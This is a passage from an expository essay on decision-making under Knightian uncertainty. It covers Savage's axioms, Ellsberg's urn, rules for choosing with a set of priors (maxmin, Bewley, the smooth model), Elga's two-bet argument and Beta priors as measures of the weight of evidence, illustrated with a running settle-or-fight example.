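A second kind of violation bears directly on Knightian uncertainty. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) imagine someone who would rather bet on either side of a fair coin than on either party to win the American presidency in six years. No probability fits these preferences, because each party would need less than a one-half chance of winning. Daniel Ellsberg's urn experiments have the same structure. A table of what each bet pays shows the conflict with the sure-thing principle.

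| | Heads, Democrat | Heads, Republican | Tails, Democrat | Tails, Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on Democrat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bet on Republican | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The bets on heads and on the Democrat have equal payoffs in the first column and in the last. If we change both bets to pay 0 in the first column and 1 in the last, the bet on heads becomes a bet on the Republican, and the bet on the Democrat becomes a bet on tails. By the sure-thing principle, someone who prefers the bet on heads to the bet on the Democrat should therefore prefer the bet on the Republican to the bet on tails, but this person prefers the bet on tails.

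Gilboa and colleagues reply that the table is artificial. The person will make only one of the bets, and has no reason to think about the event "heads and a Democrat, or tails and a Republican" until a theorist brings it up. Even someone who understands the conflict may think it less irrational to violate the axiom than to invent a probability for the election. The charge of artificiality is not very convincing here, because anyone can watch the coin and the election and see which column occurred. It is stronger for a president deciding whether to go to war. Each column of that table describes the results of both war and peace, and a president who attacks will never learn what peace would have brought, so nobody can find out which column was true.

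### Do choices show beliefs?

Even an agent that satisfied every axiom might not believe the probabilities that Savage's theorem assigns to it. Suppose one holder gives its capability a 40% chance of working and values each unit of the resource equally in all circumstances. Another gives it a 25% chance but values each unit twice as much if the capability works, perhaps because it expects to need the resource more in that case. The second holder weighs success against failure at 0.25 × 2 to 0.75, the same ratio as 0.40 to 0.60, so the two will always make the same choices. Savage's method assumes that utilities do not vary with the state, so it will assign 40% to both.

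Binmore gives the example of a roulette player who knows the true odds but feels lucky. If her bets are consistent, they reveal subjective probabilities that differ from the odds she knows. On Savage's theory, these probabilities are as legitimate as anyone's, even though one might say that she plays for the thrill.

Deriving probabilities from preferences is also a problem when an agent faces something new. Gilboa and colleagues describe a driver who fastens her seat belt only on highways and could learn from this habit that she considers highways more dangerous. But someone choosing between a sure payment and a bet on a nuclear war in Asia within five years has no such habit to examine. They would have to think about how likely a war is before they could have a preference, so their probability cannot come from the preference. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that choices come before beliefs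 mostly in familiar situations, where people could have estimated a frequency anyway.

Economists who only want to predict behavior can reply that they don't care what is in the agent's head. That reply is of little use to an agent that wants advice on a choice it has not yet made, because an adviser cannot infer a probability from that choice and then use the probability to recommend the same choice. On the usual view, people should follow the axioms even though they often break them. *Savage Revisited* (Shafer 1986) disputes this, arguing that Savage's case for following the axioms itself depends on empirical assumptions that research has refuted.

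### Coherence does not select a prior

Ramsey distinguished a "lesser logic" of consistency from a larger logic of inductive reasoning, and the sure-loss argument belongs to the lesser one. Gilboa and colleagues show that consistency rules out little. They imagine a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the world's best economists. When he fails his exams, he updates by Bayes' rule and concludes that his professors are not smart enough to appreciate him. He may satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but he is still delusional, and no evidence can change his mind because he began by giving the alternative a probability of zero.

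Bayesians usually answer that evidence eventually brings different priors together. Binmore objects that the theorems behind this answer guarantee convergence on the true probabilities only under certain conditions, one of which is that the prior rules out no possible state. He adds that the speed of convergence depends on the prior. The theorems also require a growing sample, which the holder does not have.

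Another answer is to assign equal probability to all possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. Gilboa and colleagues test this with a sign advertising a talk on "Cydophines and Abordites", words they made up. If the possibilities are simply that all cydophines are abordites or that not all are, each has a probability of one-half. But we could instead list four possibilities, namely that cydophines are a kind of abordite, that abordites are a kind of cydophine, that the two are entirely separate, or that none of these is true. The probability that all cydophines are abordites is then one-quarter. The rule doesn't determine which list to use.

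Savage admitted that his axioms would not bring people to agreement. He believed that decisions depend on something besides taste that, like taste, is not open to dispute. He and de Finetti did not consider this a defect, since ordinary logic does not supply true premises either. But it limits how much their arguments can help the holder, because a prior that favors settling can be as coherent as one that favors fighting. Gilboa asks someone who says 0.6 when a colleague says 0.4 why, if they are so sure of their number, they can't convince the colleague. A subjective Bayesian can answer that they have no obligation to convince anyone. That answer is easier to accept when the person who chose the number also bears the consequences.

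### Small worlds

Savage thought it "ridiculous" and "preposterous" to treat all worlds as small. Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* explains his position through two proverbs that Savage used, "Look before you leap" and "Cross that bridge when you come to it". An agent can always look before it leaps in a small world, but in a large world there are some bridges it cannot cross until it reaches them.

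Binmore attributes the restriction to Savage's view of how agents form priors. In this view, an agent starts with gut feelings about what it would believe after each possible course of events. It adjusts these until they are consistent, and a single prior can then reproduce all of them through Bayes' rule. The prior is the result of the agent's thinking, whereas Bayesians today usually treat it as the starting point.

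Suppose the holder's gut feeling is that the chance of success is 40% now, but would be 80% if the capability passed its test and 20% if it failed. The holder also thinks the capability has a 54% chance of passing. These figures are inconsistent. The holder's present probability should equal the weighted average of its possible later ones, which is 0.54 × 0.80 + 0.46 × 0.20, or about 52%. It could lower its later figures to 67% and 9%, or raise its present one to 52%. The axioms permit either correction, but Savage, as Binmore presents him, would have the holder keep the judgments it is most confident in. The choice matters because the holder should accept an offer of 35 if its present probability is 40%, but refuse it at 52%.

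An agent can easily consider what it would believe after each possible result of a single test. But a problem involving 30 yes-or-no questions has more than a billion states, and the agent would need to do this for every possible sequence of answers. If it cannot finish, Binmore sees no reason to expect its remaining beliefs to form a single prior, or even a tidy set of priors. It also cannot prepare for events it has not thought of.

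Savage's text is a little less strict than Binmore suggests. In his opening chapters, he writes that taking the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle, and his main objection to a world consisting of the whole history of the universe is that it is too vague. But the practical limit is clear, and it matters for confrontations. Binmore accepts Bayesian methods in game theory because he considers a game a small world almost by definition. That is reasonable when the players know the rules. The holder and the rival have no rule book, so each can have a coherent prior over the game it has written down without knowing how well that game matches the confrontation.

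### When violating the axioms may be more rational

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler take the objection further and argue that obeying the axioms can be less rational than violating them. They ask what an American administration should do about a country that may be building nuclear weapons. Experts disagree about the chance that the country will have a working weapon within a year, and no evidence settles the question. War may be the best decision if the chance is 90%, and peace if it is 20%. They think it would be irrational for the administration to pick 90% in order to satisfy Savage's axioms and then start a war because of it.

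Gilboa and colleagues describe two alternatives. The administration can keep to a default, here peace, unless it has good reason to depart from it, which means giving up completeness. Or it can use the maxmin rule, comparing the options by their lowest expected utility over all the probabilities it considers reasonable, which means giving up the sure-thing principle. They concede that neither is perfectly rational, since the first can protect the status quo for no good reason and the second violates an axiom they find attractive. They think rationality requires beliefs to be both consistent with one another and justified by evidence, and that sometimes no decision can meet both requirements. They compare this to a moral dilemma in which someone feels they ought to give money to a beggar and also ought to treat all equally poor people alike, but cannot do both.

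The alternatives involve judgments that are just as hard to justify as a prior, because somebody has to decide what counts as the default and which probabilities are reasonable. Being cautious also does not always mean choosing peace. If the reasonable probabilities run up to 90%, leaving the country alone may have a worse worst case than attacking it.

A Bayesian can also reply that the prior need not be as arbitrary as the example suggests, because the administration does not have to justify choosing 90% over 89%. It can calculate the probability above which war would be the better choice, as the holder did when it found that fighting beats an offer of 35 only above 45%, and then judge whether the evidence supports a probability above or below that threshold. If all the experts' figures fall on one side, their disagreement does not affect the decision. If the figures run from 20% to 90%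 and the threshold is 45%, the administration still has to choose, and coherence does not determine which expert it should believe.

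## Ambiguity and decisions with a set of priors

An agent that cannot tell which expert to believe could keep all of their estimates and choose by a rule that uses the whole set. Interest in such rules goes back to Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, who in 1961 published several choice problems in which many people's bets fit no single prior. Ellsberg called such situations ambiguous, and economists now call a preference for known odds over unknown ones ambiguity aversion.

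### Ellsberg's three-color urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person bets on the color of one ball drawn at random, and a winning bet pays 100. The person first chooses between a bet that wins on red and one that wins on black, and then between a bet that wins on red or yellow and one that wins on black or yellow.

Many people bet on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second. They know how many balls would win each bet, 30 for the first and 60 for the second. But no single prior is consistent with both choices. Red has a probability of 1/3, so preferring it to black implies that black has a probability below 1/3. Preferring "black or yellow", which has a probability of 2/3, to "red or yellow" implies that yellow also has a probability below 1/3, since red accounts for 1/3 of the second option. Black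 and yellow together would then have a probability below 2/3, but 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow.

Risk aversion cannot explain the pattern. Every bet pays either 100 or nothing, so an expected-utility maximizer picks whichever bet is more likely to win, however risk-averse it is. The pattern violates Savage's sure-thing principle, under which yellow should not affect the choice within either pair, because both bets pay the same amount if yellow is drawn.

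The maxmin rule, for which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989, produces both choices. An agent that considers every mix of black and yellow possible has a set of priors in which the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3.

| Bet | Probability of winning | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 | 66.7 |
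| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

An agent that compares the lowest figures prefers red to black, by 33.3 to 0, and black or yellow to red or yellow, by 66.7 to 33.3. It makes the same choices even if it rules out the extreme mixes. If it is sure that the urn holds between 20 and 40 black balls, for example, the lowest figures rise only to 22.2 for black and 55.6 for red or yellow.

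One objection is that a person can remove the ambiguity by letting a fair coin decide whether they bet on black or yellow. If b is the probability of black, their chance of winning is ½ × b + ½ × (2/3 − b) = 1/3, whatever the mix, which is as good as betting on red. But this helps only if they judge the bet before the toss, because once the coin has landed, they hold a bet on one color and know as little about it as before.

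### Savage's reaction

Ellsberg tried out his problems on colleagues in the late 1950s and later wrote that Savage, tested in February 1958, had knowingly violated his own axioms. Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, searched Savage's letters for his account. When de Finetti asked about Ellsberg's claim in 1962, Savage did not deny it. He replied that there might be "a grain of truth" in what Ellsberg was trying to say, but that he found it very difficult to clear his own head on the subject. By contrast, he had called his first answers to Allais's lotteries an error and changed them. The lack of a denial is weak evidence of what Savage thought, and Zappia admits that the inference is speculative.

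Savage was not persuaded, however. In May 1962 he told the economist William Fellner, who had raised a similar criticism, that Ellsberg's ideas did not advance the theory of how people ought to choose. A year later Fellner named the sure-thing principle as the assumption he found arbitrary. Savage answered that he trusted he "would not be blind to a better system should one come along". He wanted a mathematical theory as complete as his own, and neither Ellsberg nor Fellner had one. Gilboa and Schmeidler published theirs in 1989, after Savage's death in 1971.

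The same correspondents disagreed about whether people regard these choices as mistakes after thinking them over. The statistician Howard Raiffa reported that subjects who had violated the axioms obeyed them once they were shown another way to look at the bets. Fellner told Savage that many very intelligent subjects kept their preference even after hearing both sides. These informal trials don't show whether Raiffa's subjects saw a mistake or gave in to their teacher.

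### Rules for choosing with a set of priors

The holder's decision whether to accept a settlement worth a fixed amount shows how the main rules differ. The holder's evidence fits any probability of success from 20% to 60%, so using the capability is worth between 10 and 50 units.

A holder that follows the maxmin rule compares the settlement with the lowest of these values and accepts anything above 10. This guarantees that its expected utility will not fall below the figure it planned on, as long as the right prior is in the set. Engineers use the same method when they have too little data to trust a single estimate. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, describes how a designer can build a set of plausible distributions from the data and pick the action with the best worst-case average.

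The economist Truman Bewley proposed in the 1980s that an agent prefers one act to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every prior in the set. Where the priors disagree, the agent has no preference and keeps to the status quo. This gives up completeness but makes keeping to a default a definite rule. For the holder, settling is better than fighting under every prior only if the settlement is worth more than 50, and worse under every prior only if it is worth less than 10. In between, the holder carries on as before. At 35, for example, a holder already living under the settlement keeps to it, while one already committed to using the capability goes ahead despite the offer. Two holders with the same evidence and options can therefore act differently because they started from different positions.

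Bewley's rule permits Ellsberg's pair of choices but does not predict it, because the priors disagree about which bet in each pair is better and neither bet is the status quo. Someone who already held either the bet on red or the bet on black would keep it rather than swap it for the other.

Another rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. If α is the weight on the worst case, using the capability is worth 10α + 50(1 − α). At α = 1 this is the maxmin rule. At α = ½ the value is 30, the same as for a Bayesian who gives the capability a 40% chance. At α = ¾ it is 20. On Ellsberg's urn, if the set includes every possible mix, any α above ½ gives the common pair of choices.

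An observer often cannot infer both the weight α and the set of priors from an agent's choices. An agent with α = ¾ and a range of 20% to 60% values every bet on the capability exactly as a maxmin agent with a range of 30% to 50% would. The first agent is less cautious and more unsure than the second, but they make the same choices. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues note in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) that the same problem arises in experiments, so a person's bets may not reveal how wide their set of priors is.

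The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, does put weights on the priors. The agent calculates an act's expected utility under each prior, transforms each result with a function that flattens out as utility rises, and averages the transformed values using the weights. Suppose the holder gives equal weight to a 20% and a 60% chance of success and uses the square root as its function. The two expected utilities are 10 and 50, their square roots are about 3.16 and 7.07, and the average is about 5.12. Squaring the average values using the capability at about 26. A Bayesian with the same weights would value it at 30. The difference, about 4 units, is the most utility the holder would give up to avoid not knowing which probability is right.

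| Rule | The holder accepts a settlement worth more than |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, success at 40% | 30 |
| Maxmin, 20% to 60% | 10 |
| Bewley's rule, already committed to fighting | 50 |
| Bewley's rule, already living under the settlement | 10 |
| Worst and best case, α = ¾ | 20 |
| Smooth model, square root | about 26 |

The smooth model changes gradually as the agent's opinions change, and it becomes ordinary expected utility when the function is linear. But it needs definite weights on the priors, so Keynes's doubts about a precise prior apply to it too.

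### The objection to worst-case choice

The maxmin rule chooses an act using a whole set of priors, so the need to act does not force an agent to settle on one probability. A better objection is that the rule judges each act only by its lowest expected value across the set. An agent using the rule accepts a settlement of 11 even though using the capability is worth more than 11 at every probability above 21%, which is nearly the agent's whole range. If another expert suggests 5% and the agent adds this figure to its set, it will accept a settlement worth nothing, and ten more experts who all said 60% would not change its choice.

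A maxmin agent chooses as if an opponent would pick the prior after seeing its choice. On Ellsberg's urn, it treats black balls as scarce when it considers a bet on black, and yellow balls as scarce when it considers a bet that wins on either red or yellow, even though the urn has the same contents in both cases. An agent that suspects a trick can include that suspicion in its prior. A confrontation does have a real opponent, but that opponent cannot change whether a capability that is already finished works.

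People in experiments may also suspect a trick, which would make their choices less puzzling. Experimenters can reduce this suspicion. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues, 2026) describes urn tasks in which a member of the research team filled in the unknown part of the urn at random, without seeing the participants' decisions. In some tasks, participants also chose which color to bet on, so nobody could have stacked the urn against a preassigned color. Other researchers can use the open dataset of 4,486 decisions to test the competing rules.

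Defenders of worst-case rules can reply that the set should contain only priors worth taking seriously. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982 that an agent grade each prior for reliability and apply the maxmin rule only to those above a cutoff. The holder could then ignore the expert who said 5%. But the decision may depend heavily on the choice of cutoff.

### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) gives a more general argument against any rule for choosing with a set of priors. He imagines offering an agent two bets, one right after the other, on a claim H, such as "it will rain tomorrow."

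| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | +15 |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 |
| Both bets | +5 | +5 |

The agent cares only about money, knows in advance that both offers are coming, and will learn nothing about H between them. If it has a precise probability p for H, bet A is worth 15 − 25p and bet B is worth 25p − 10. It wants A if p is below 60% and B if p is above 40%, so it always takes at least one. Elga then supposes that the agent's probability covers the range from 10% to 80%. Bet A is now worth anything from −5 to 12.5, and bet B anything from −7.5 to 10. The agent seems free to refuse each bet. Yet if it refuses both, it gets nothing, though it knew from the start that accepting both would guarantee it 5.

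Elga considers several replies open to someone who thinks a rational agent can have a range of probabilities. One is that the agent could bet as if its probability were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to the agent. But if the evidence is too vague to support a probability of 45%, Elga sees no reason why it should support a price of $45.

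Or the agent's range could narrow whenever it acts. Refusing A would then leave it with a range of 60% to 80%, so it would accept B. Elga objects that the agent has learned nothing about the weather. On this proposal, someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho.

Finally, the agent could keep its beliefs unchanged but follow a plan, or judge its whole series of choices together. Either way, it would have to accept B after refusing A. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B's possible payoffs are the same for her whether or not she has refused A. He concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept B after refusing A but let her refuse B otherwise.

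In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that the maxmin rule escapes this argument. The agent can reason backward from the second offer. If it has accepted A, adding B turns a possible loss into a certain gain of 5, so it will accept B. If it has refused A, B alone has a lowest expected value of −7.5, so it will refuse B and finish with nothing. Since 5 is better than nothing, it accepts both. Elga credits others, including Sahlin and Paul Weirich, with pointing this out.

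The argument still applies to Bewley's rule and others that leave choices open. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires of a series of choices, and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can choose reasonably. The case of Sally partly supports them. After refusing A, she has no preference between taking B and refusing it, so she can keep to a plan of taking B without doing something she considers worse. Her range of probabilities therefore does not force the loss on her, but Elga's point is that nothing in her beliefs and desires at that moment forbids it. Whether this counts against her depends on whether a rational agent may give weight to its own earlier choices.

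### Changing plans and refusing information

The maxmin rule avoids Elga's trap but has trouble with information. The maxmin agent described earlier prefers to bet on black or yellow. Suppose someone draws a ball and, before the agent commits to a bet, offers to tell it for free whether the ball is yellow.

Suppose the agent hears whether the ball is yellow before it chooses between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black or yellow. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, the agent has to choose between red and black. The urn contains 30 red balls and between 0 and 60 black ones, so when the agent updates each of its priors by Bayes' rule, the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1 and that of black from 0 to 2/3. The agent now prefers red, whose lowest expected payoff is 33.3, to black, whose lowest is 0. It had planned to bet on black or yellow, but it abandons that plan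 after hearing that the ball is not yellow, and it would have been indifferent between the bets after hearing that the ball was yellow. Economists call this change of plan dynamic inconsistency.

An agent that foresees its own change of mind will not want to hear the answer. If it chooses now, its expected payoff is 66.7 under every prior. If it listens first, it will end up with the bet that wins on red or yellow, whose lowest expected payoff is 33.3. It would therefore pay up to 33.3 to avoid hearing the answer. A Bayesian never has a reason to pay to avoid information about an urn, because it can listen and still make the same choice, and it expects its choice after listening to be at least as good, by its present standards, as the one it would make now.

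The agent could avoid changing its mind by sticking to black after hearing that the ball is not yellow. But then its choice between red and black would depend on what yellow would have paid, even though it knows the ball is not yellow. It would pick black if yellow would have paid 100 and red if yellow would have paid nothing. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argue that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behavior that most economists would call absurd, such as aversion to information and sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs. They take this as a reason to doubt that the choices are rational.

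Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that such behavior results from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. The urn example shows one such trade-off: the agent pays to avoid learning the color because that is its only way of holding itself to a plan it prefers. If it could commit to black or yellow beforehand, learning the color would do it no harm. People sometimes limit their later choices for similar reasons, for instance by locking away savings. But they usually do so because they expect to be tempted, whereas the maxmin agent expects to abandon its plan only because it will know more.

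A Bayesian holder has no reason to refuse a free test of its capability if the rival cannot see the result, but a maxmin holder might refuse in some cases and then go into a confrontation knowing less than it could have. An adviser who recommends maxmin for situations with little evidence has to explain why it can discourage an agent from collecting more.

### How people choose when the odds are unknown

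Since 1961 experimenters have repeated Ellsberg's tests many times and found that people often prefer known odds, but the result depends on how the experimenters ask and how they pay. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky reported in 1995 that the preference appeared when people could compare a clear bet with a vague one, but not when they judged the vague bet alone. Experimenters also often have people make many choices and then pay out on one picked at random. The random pick works like the coin in the objection to Ellsberg's urn: someone who bets on black in one round and on yellow in another, and thinks of the whole session as one gamble, faces no ambiguity. Dembo and colleagues cite research in which this payment method cut measured ambiguity aversion roughly in half.

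A single pair of bets also cannot show whether a person is following a consistent rule or choosing carelessly. Dembo and colleagues therefore used data in which each of 154 people made 50 decisions. In every round, the subject divided a budget among three accounts whose prices varied at random. One of three states would occur, and only the tokens in the matching account would pay out. Subjects knew that one state had a probability of 1/3 and that the other two had a combined probability of 2/3, as with the colors in Ellsberg's urn. A subject could avoid the ambiguity by putting equal amounts in the two uncertain accounts. The researchers compared these data with a second experiment, in which 168 people made the same kind of decisions but knew that each state had a probability of 1/3.

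The researchers scored each person by how much every budget would have to shrink before the person's choices fit a given theory. A score of 0.95 for expected utility means the choices fit after a reduction of 5%, which can be read as the share of the budget the person wastes through inconsistency. Nobody in the first experiment fit expected utility perfectly, and only 20 people fit any stable set of preferences perfectly. But scores for expected utility were about as high when two of the probabilities were unknown as when all three were known, and the two distributions of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.23).

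This result counts against the expectation that unknown odds make people less consistent, but Ellsberg could still be right. Expected utility fit the choices imperfectly in both experiments, for partly different reasons. The researchers also tested a broad class of theories that use sets of priors. These theories treat the two uncertain states alike but let their weights vary from choice to choice. Under expected utility, 28.6% of people scored above 0.9, compared with 68.2% under the broader class. A more flexible theory will always fit at least as well, so the researchers also simulated people who chose at random but fit a single equal prior about as well as the real people did. Allowing a set of priors improved the fit more for the real people than for the simulated ones, which suggests that the real people were responding to the ambiguity.

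The improvement varied greatly between subjects. One subject nearly always put equal amounts in the two uncertain accounts and a different amount in the third, and scored 0.66 for expected utility and 0.93 for the broader class. Another spent the same amount on each account whatever the prices, as an expected-utility maximizer with a certain attitude to risk would, and scored 0.99. For 80 of the 154 subjects, allowing a set of priors explained more than half of the departure from expected utility. In the experiment with known odds, the comparable gain from dropping expected utility was only about a fifth of what remained unexplained.

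Dembo and colleagues then tested the weighted average of best and worst cases. For most people, the weight α that fit best was a little above ½, which is mild ambiguity aversion. An α close to 1, the maxmin rule applied to every possible mix, fit badly on average. This does not rule out maxmin with a narrower set of priors, because the weight and the set are hard to separate. Someone with α = 0.55 makes the same choices as a maxmin agent who thinks each uncertain state has a probability between 30% and about 37%. Either way, people behaved as if their priors were fairly close to precise.

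The weighted average explained 66 people's choices better than a rival theory in which people have a single prior with equal probabilities but do not maximize expected utility, for example because they give bad outcomes extra weight. The rival theory did better for 69 people, and the two tied for the remaining 19. Yoram Halevy had also found earlier that no single model accounted for everyone. David Ahn and colleagues, who originally collected the data on unknown odds, could not reject expected utility for a majority of their subjects.

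The experiment also bears on Bewley's idea that people lack some preferences. All 134 people whose choices were inconsistent had at least one pair of rounds in which the choice in each round implied that they preferred it to their choice in the other. Dembo and colleagues read such reversals as a sign of incomplete preferences. If unknown probabilities caused the reversals, they should be more common when the odds are unknown, but the median person had four in both experiments. The subjects may have been unsure how much risk they wanted to take, or may have found the task hard.

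The design limits how far these results extend to decisions without precedent. The two uncertain states were interchangeable, so the obvious prior gave each a probability of 1/3, and the researchers found that no other single prior fit the group's choices noticeably better. The holder's two states, in which its capability works or fails, have no such symmetry. People who behave almost like Bayesians when there is a natural prior may behave differently when they have to come up with one themselves.

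## Wide priors and the weight of evidence

A Bayesian can describe how little the holder knows about its capability with a single prior instead of a set of priors. The holder treats the capability as having an unknown success rate, meaning the share of uses that would succeed in a very long series, and spreads the prior over the possible rates. An unprecedented case is one where this prior is wide. Evidence usually narrows it, and what Knight called risk is the limiting case where hardly any spread remains. If this account is right, unprecedented situations differ from ordinary ones only in degree.

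### Two priors that give the same number

Statisticians often use a Beta distribution for a prior of this kind. It has two parameters, a and b, and its density at a success rate r is proportional to r^(a−1) × (1 − r)^(b−1). Its average, a ÷ (a + b), is the probability that the next trial succeeds. Under Bayes' rule, each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 1 to b.

Beta(1, 1) is the flat prior that Langlois used for the football team, and it puts equal weight on every rate from 0 to 1. Beta(100, 100) is the prior of an agent that started from the flat prior and then saw 99 successes and 99 failures. Beta(100, 100) puts about 95% of its probability on rates between 0.43 and 0.57.

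| | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(100, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next trial succeeds | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| The same after one success | 0.667 | 0.502 |
| The same after ten successes in a row | 0.917 | 0.524 |
| Probability that the next two trials both succeed | 0.333 | 0.251 |

The essay *The Ap distribution*, about an idea of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, describes a more extreme contrast. One coin is known to be fair. Another always lands the same way up, but nobody knows which way. Before the first toss, heads has a probability of 1/2 for both coins. A single toss reveals how the second coin always lands, while no number of tosses would change the probability for the first. On the essay's interpretation, Jaynes's distribution is over the probabilities an agent might reach after unlimited further evidence. Its average is the agent's present probability, and its spread shows how far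 that probability could still move. This version does not require a series of similar trials, so a Bayesian can apply it to a single confrontation.

### When the width matters

Suppose the holder can choose between a ticket that pays 1 if the capability works and a sure payment of 0.55. This choice is the holder's original problem rescaled, except that the rival's offer is raised from 35 units to 45.

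The ticket is worth 0.50 under both priors, so a holder who has to choose now should take the sure payment. At a success rate of r the ticket is worth r on average, so its value under a prior is that prior's average of r. Rates above and below 0.50 cancel out in that average, however widely they are spread. The smooth model avoids this result by transforming the expected utilities before averaging them, but an ordinary expected-utility maximizer has no reason to do that.

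Suppose the holder can first run one free test, which succeeds at the same rate as a real use. Under the flat prior, the test has an even chance of succeeding, which would raise the ticket's value to 0.667. If it fails, the holder takes the sure payment of 0.55. The expected value with the test is 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.608, so the test is worth about 0.058 more than taking the payment immediately. Under Beta(100, 100), a success would raise the ticket's value only to 0.502. The holder would take the payment either way, so the test is worth nothing. It would take at least 23 straight successes for the holder to choose the ticket instead.

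In *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note published sixty years after his death, Ramsey (1990) proved that free information never has a negative expected value for a Bayesian. He plotted the agent's expected payoff against its probability p, assuming it takes the best act at each value of p. The curve is convex, so a straight line between two of its points never falls below it. A test will move p to one of two values that average to p, so the agent's expected payoff with the test lies on the line between the curve's points at those values. The gap between the line and the curve at p is the value of the test.

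In the ticket example, the curve is level at 0.55 until p reaches 0.55 and then rises. The flat prior's updated estimates of p, 1/3 and 2/3, lie on opposite sides of the bend, so the line between them passes above the curve. The narrow prior's updated estimates both lie on the level part, so the line between them lies on the curve.

The word "weight" in Ramsey's title refers to Keynes, who had been unable to say when an agent should stop collecting evidence and act. For a Bayesian, the agent should stop when more evidence is no longer worth its cost. Under the flat prior, a second test would add only about 0.008 on average. If each test costs 0.03, an agent with this prior should run one test and then decide. The same reasoning can justify delay, since an agent with a wide prior may gain a lot by waiting for information.

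But this answer depends on the prior. A holder that can't tell whether Beta(1, 1) or Beta(100, 100) better describes its evidence doesn't know whether the test is worth 0.058 or nothing.

Width can also matter when the agent learns nothing, if the same unknown rate governs several outcomes. Suppose the holder's plan requires the capability to work twice. As the table shows, the plan has a 1/3 chance of success under the flat prior and about a 1/4 chance under the narrow one. One success makes a second more likely when the agent is unsure of the rate. A holder that multiplied 0.5 by 0.5 would be treating its guess as a measured frequency.

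### Is width what Keynes meant by weight?

Keynes wrote that the more people know about a phenomenon, the less each new experience usually changes their opinion. The philosopher Jakob Donskov calls a belief resilient when new evidence changes it little, and argues that a loss of resilience can affect what it is rational to do. Suppose the holder learns that its adviser often misjudges new technology, but not whether the adviser's estimates tend to be too high or too low. Some philosophers would replace the holder's 40% with a range. On Donskov's approach, the holder can keep the 40% but should be readier to change it.

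But more weight does not always mean a narrower spread, as Keynes's example of a quantity between 5 and 9 showed. Beta distributions can also widen as evidence accumulates. Suppose the holder starts from the flat prior and sees nine successes in nine tests. Its prior for the next test is then Beta(10, 1), with an average of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.083. If the tenth test fails, its prior becomes Beta(10, 2), with an average of 0.83 and a larger standard deviation of 0.103.

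A Bayesian could measure weight by a + b instead, which goes up by 1 with every trial. This works well for tests that closely resemble one another. But the holder also has engineers' reports and intelligence about the rival's defenses, and there is no rule for how many trials a report should count as.

Keynes also rejected the view that more evidence makes a probability more likely to be the right one. On his definition, a probability of 1/2 based on little evidence could be just as correct as one of 3/4 based on more. A Bayesian with a Beta prior can accept this, because the prior is spread over possible success rates, which are facts about the world, and not over possible answers to what the Bayesian should believe. This argument is less clear for an event that will happen only once, where the "rate" describes an imaginary series.

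Karl Popper raised a puzzle about the weight of evidence that a wide prior handles well. If the probability of heads is 1/2 before any tosses, and still 1/2 after thousands of tosses that came out even, we seem to have learned nothing from them. A Bayesian can answer that the tosses narrowed the distribution over the coin's bias, even though its average stayed the same. Peden (2018) instead measures weight with imprecise probabilities, using a set of priors in place of a single wide one.

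### A half from ignorance and a half from evidence

In a comparison similar to Bradley and Drechsler's, Gilboa and colleagues contrast a coin that has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses with a stranger's coin. A Bayesian who sees no difference between the two sides of the stranger's coin gives both coins a 50% chance of heads. Gilboa and colleagues object that the Bayesian approach cannot distinguish a symmetry that evidence supports from one that comes from knowing nothing.

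A Bayesian can still distinguish the two coins, so the objection goes too far if it denies this. An agent who starts from a flat prior has the distribution Beta(501, 501) for the tested coin and Beta(1, 1) for the stranger's coin. The agent will respond differently to the next toss of each, and may pay to test one but not the other.

Gilboa and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that an agent can include the amount of evidence in its description of the states, but point out that the agent then needs a prior over this larger set of states and has no additional information to base it on. The flat prior implies many definite probabilities, such as a 10% chance that the capability's success rate is above 90% and a 1% chance that it is above 99%. If the holder's evidence does not justify a probability of 0.5, it is hard to see how it could justify these figures. The essay *Should you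 go with your best guess?* raises the alternative of suspending judgment. An agent asked whether one outcome is more likely than another, less likely or equally likely could then sometimes answer "none of the above".

The Bayesian reply about thresholds applies here too. For the ticket with no test, any prior that averages less than 0.55 leads to the same decision, whatever its shape. But the decision then depends entirely on the average, which Keynes thought the evidence might fail to justify.

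### How equal chances depend on the list

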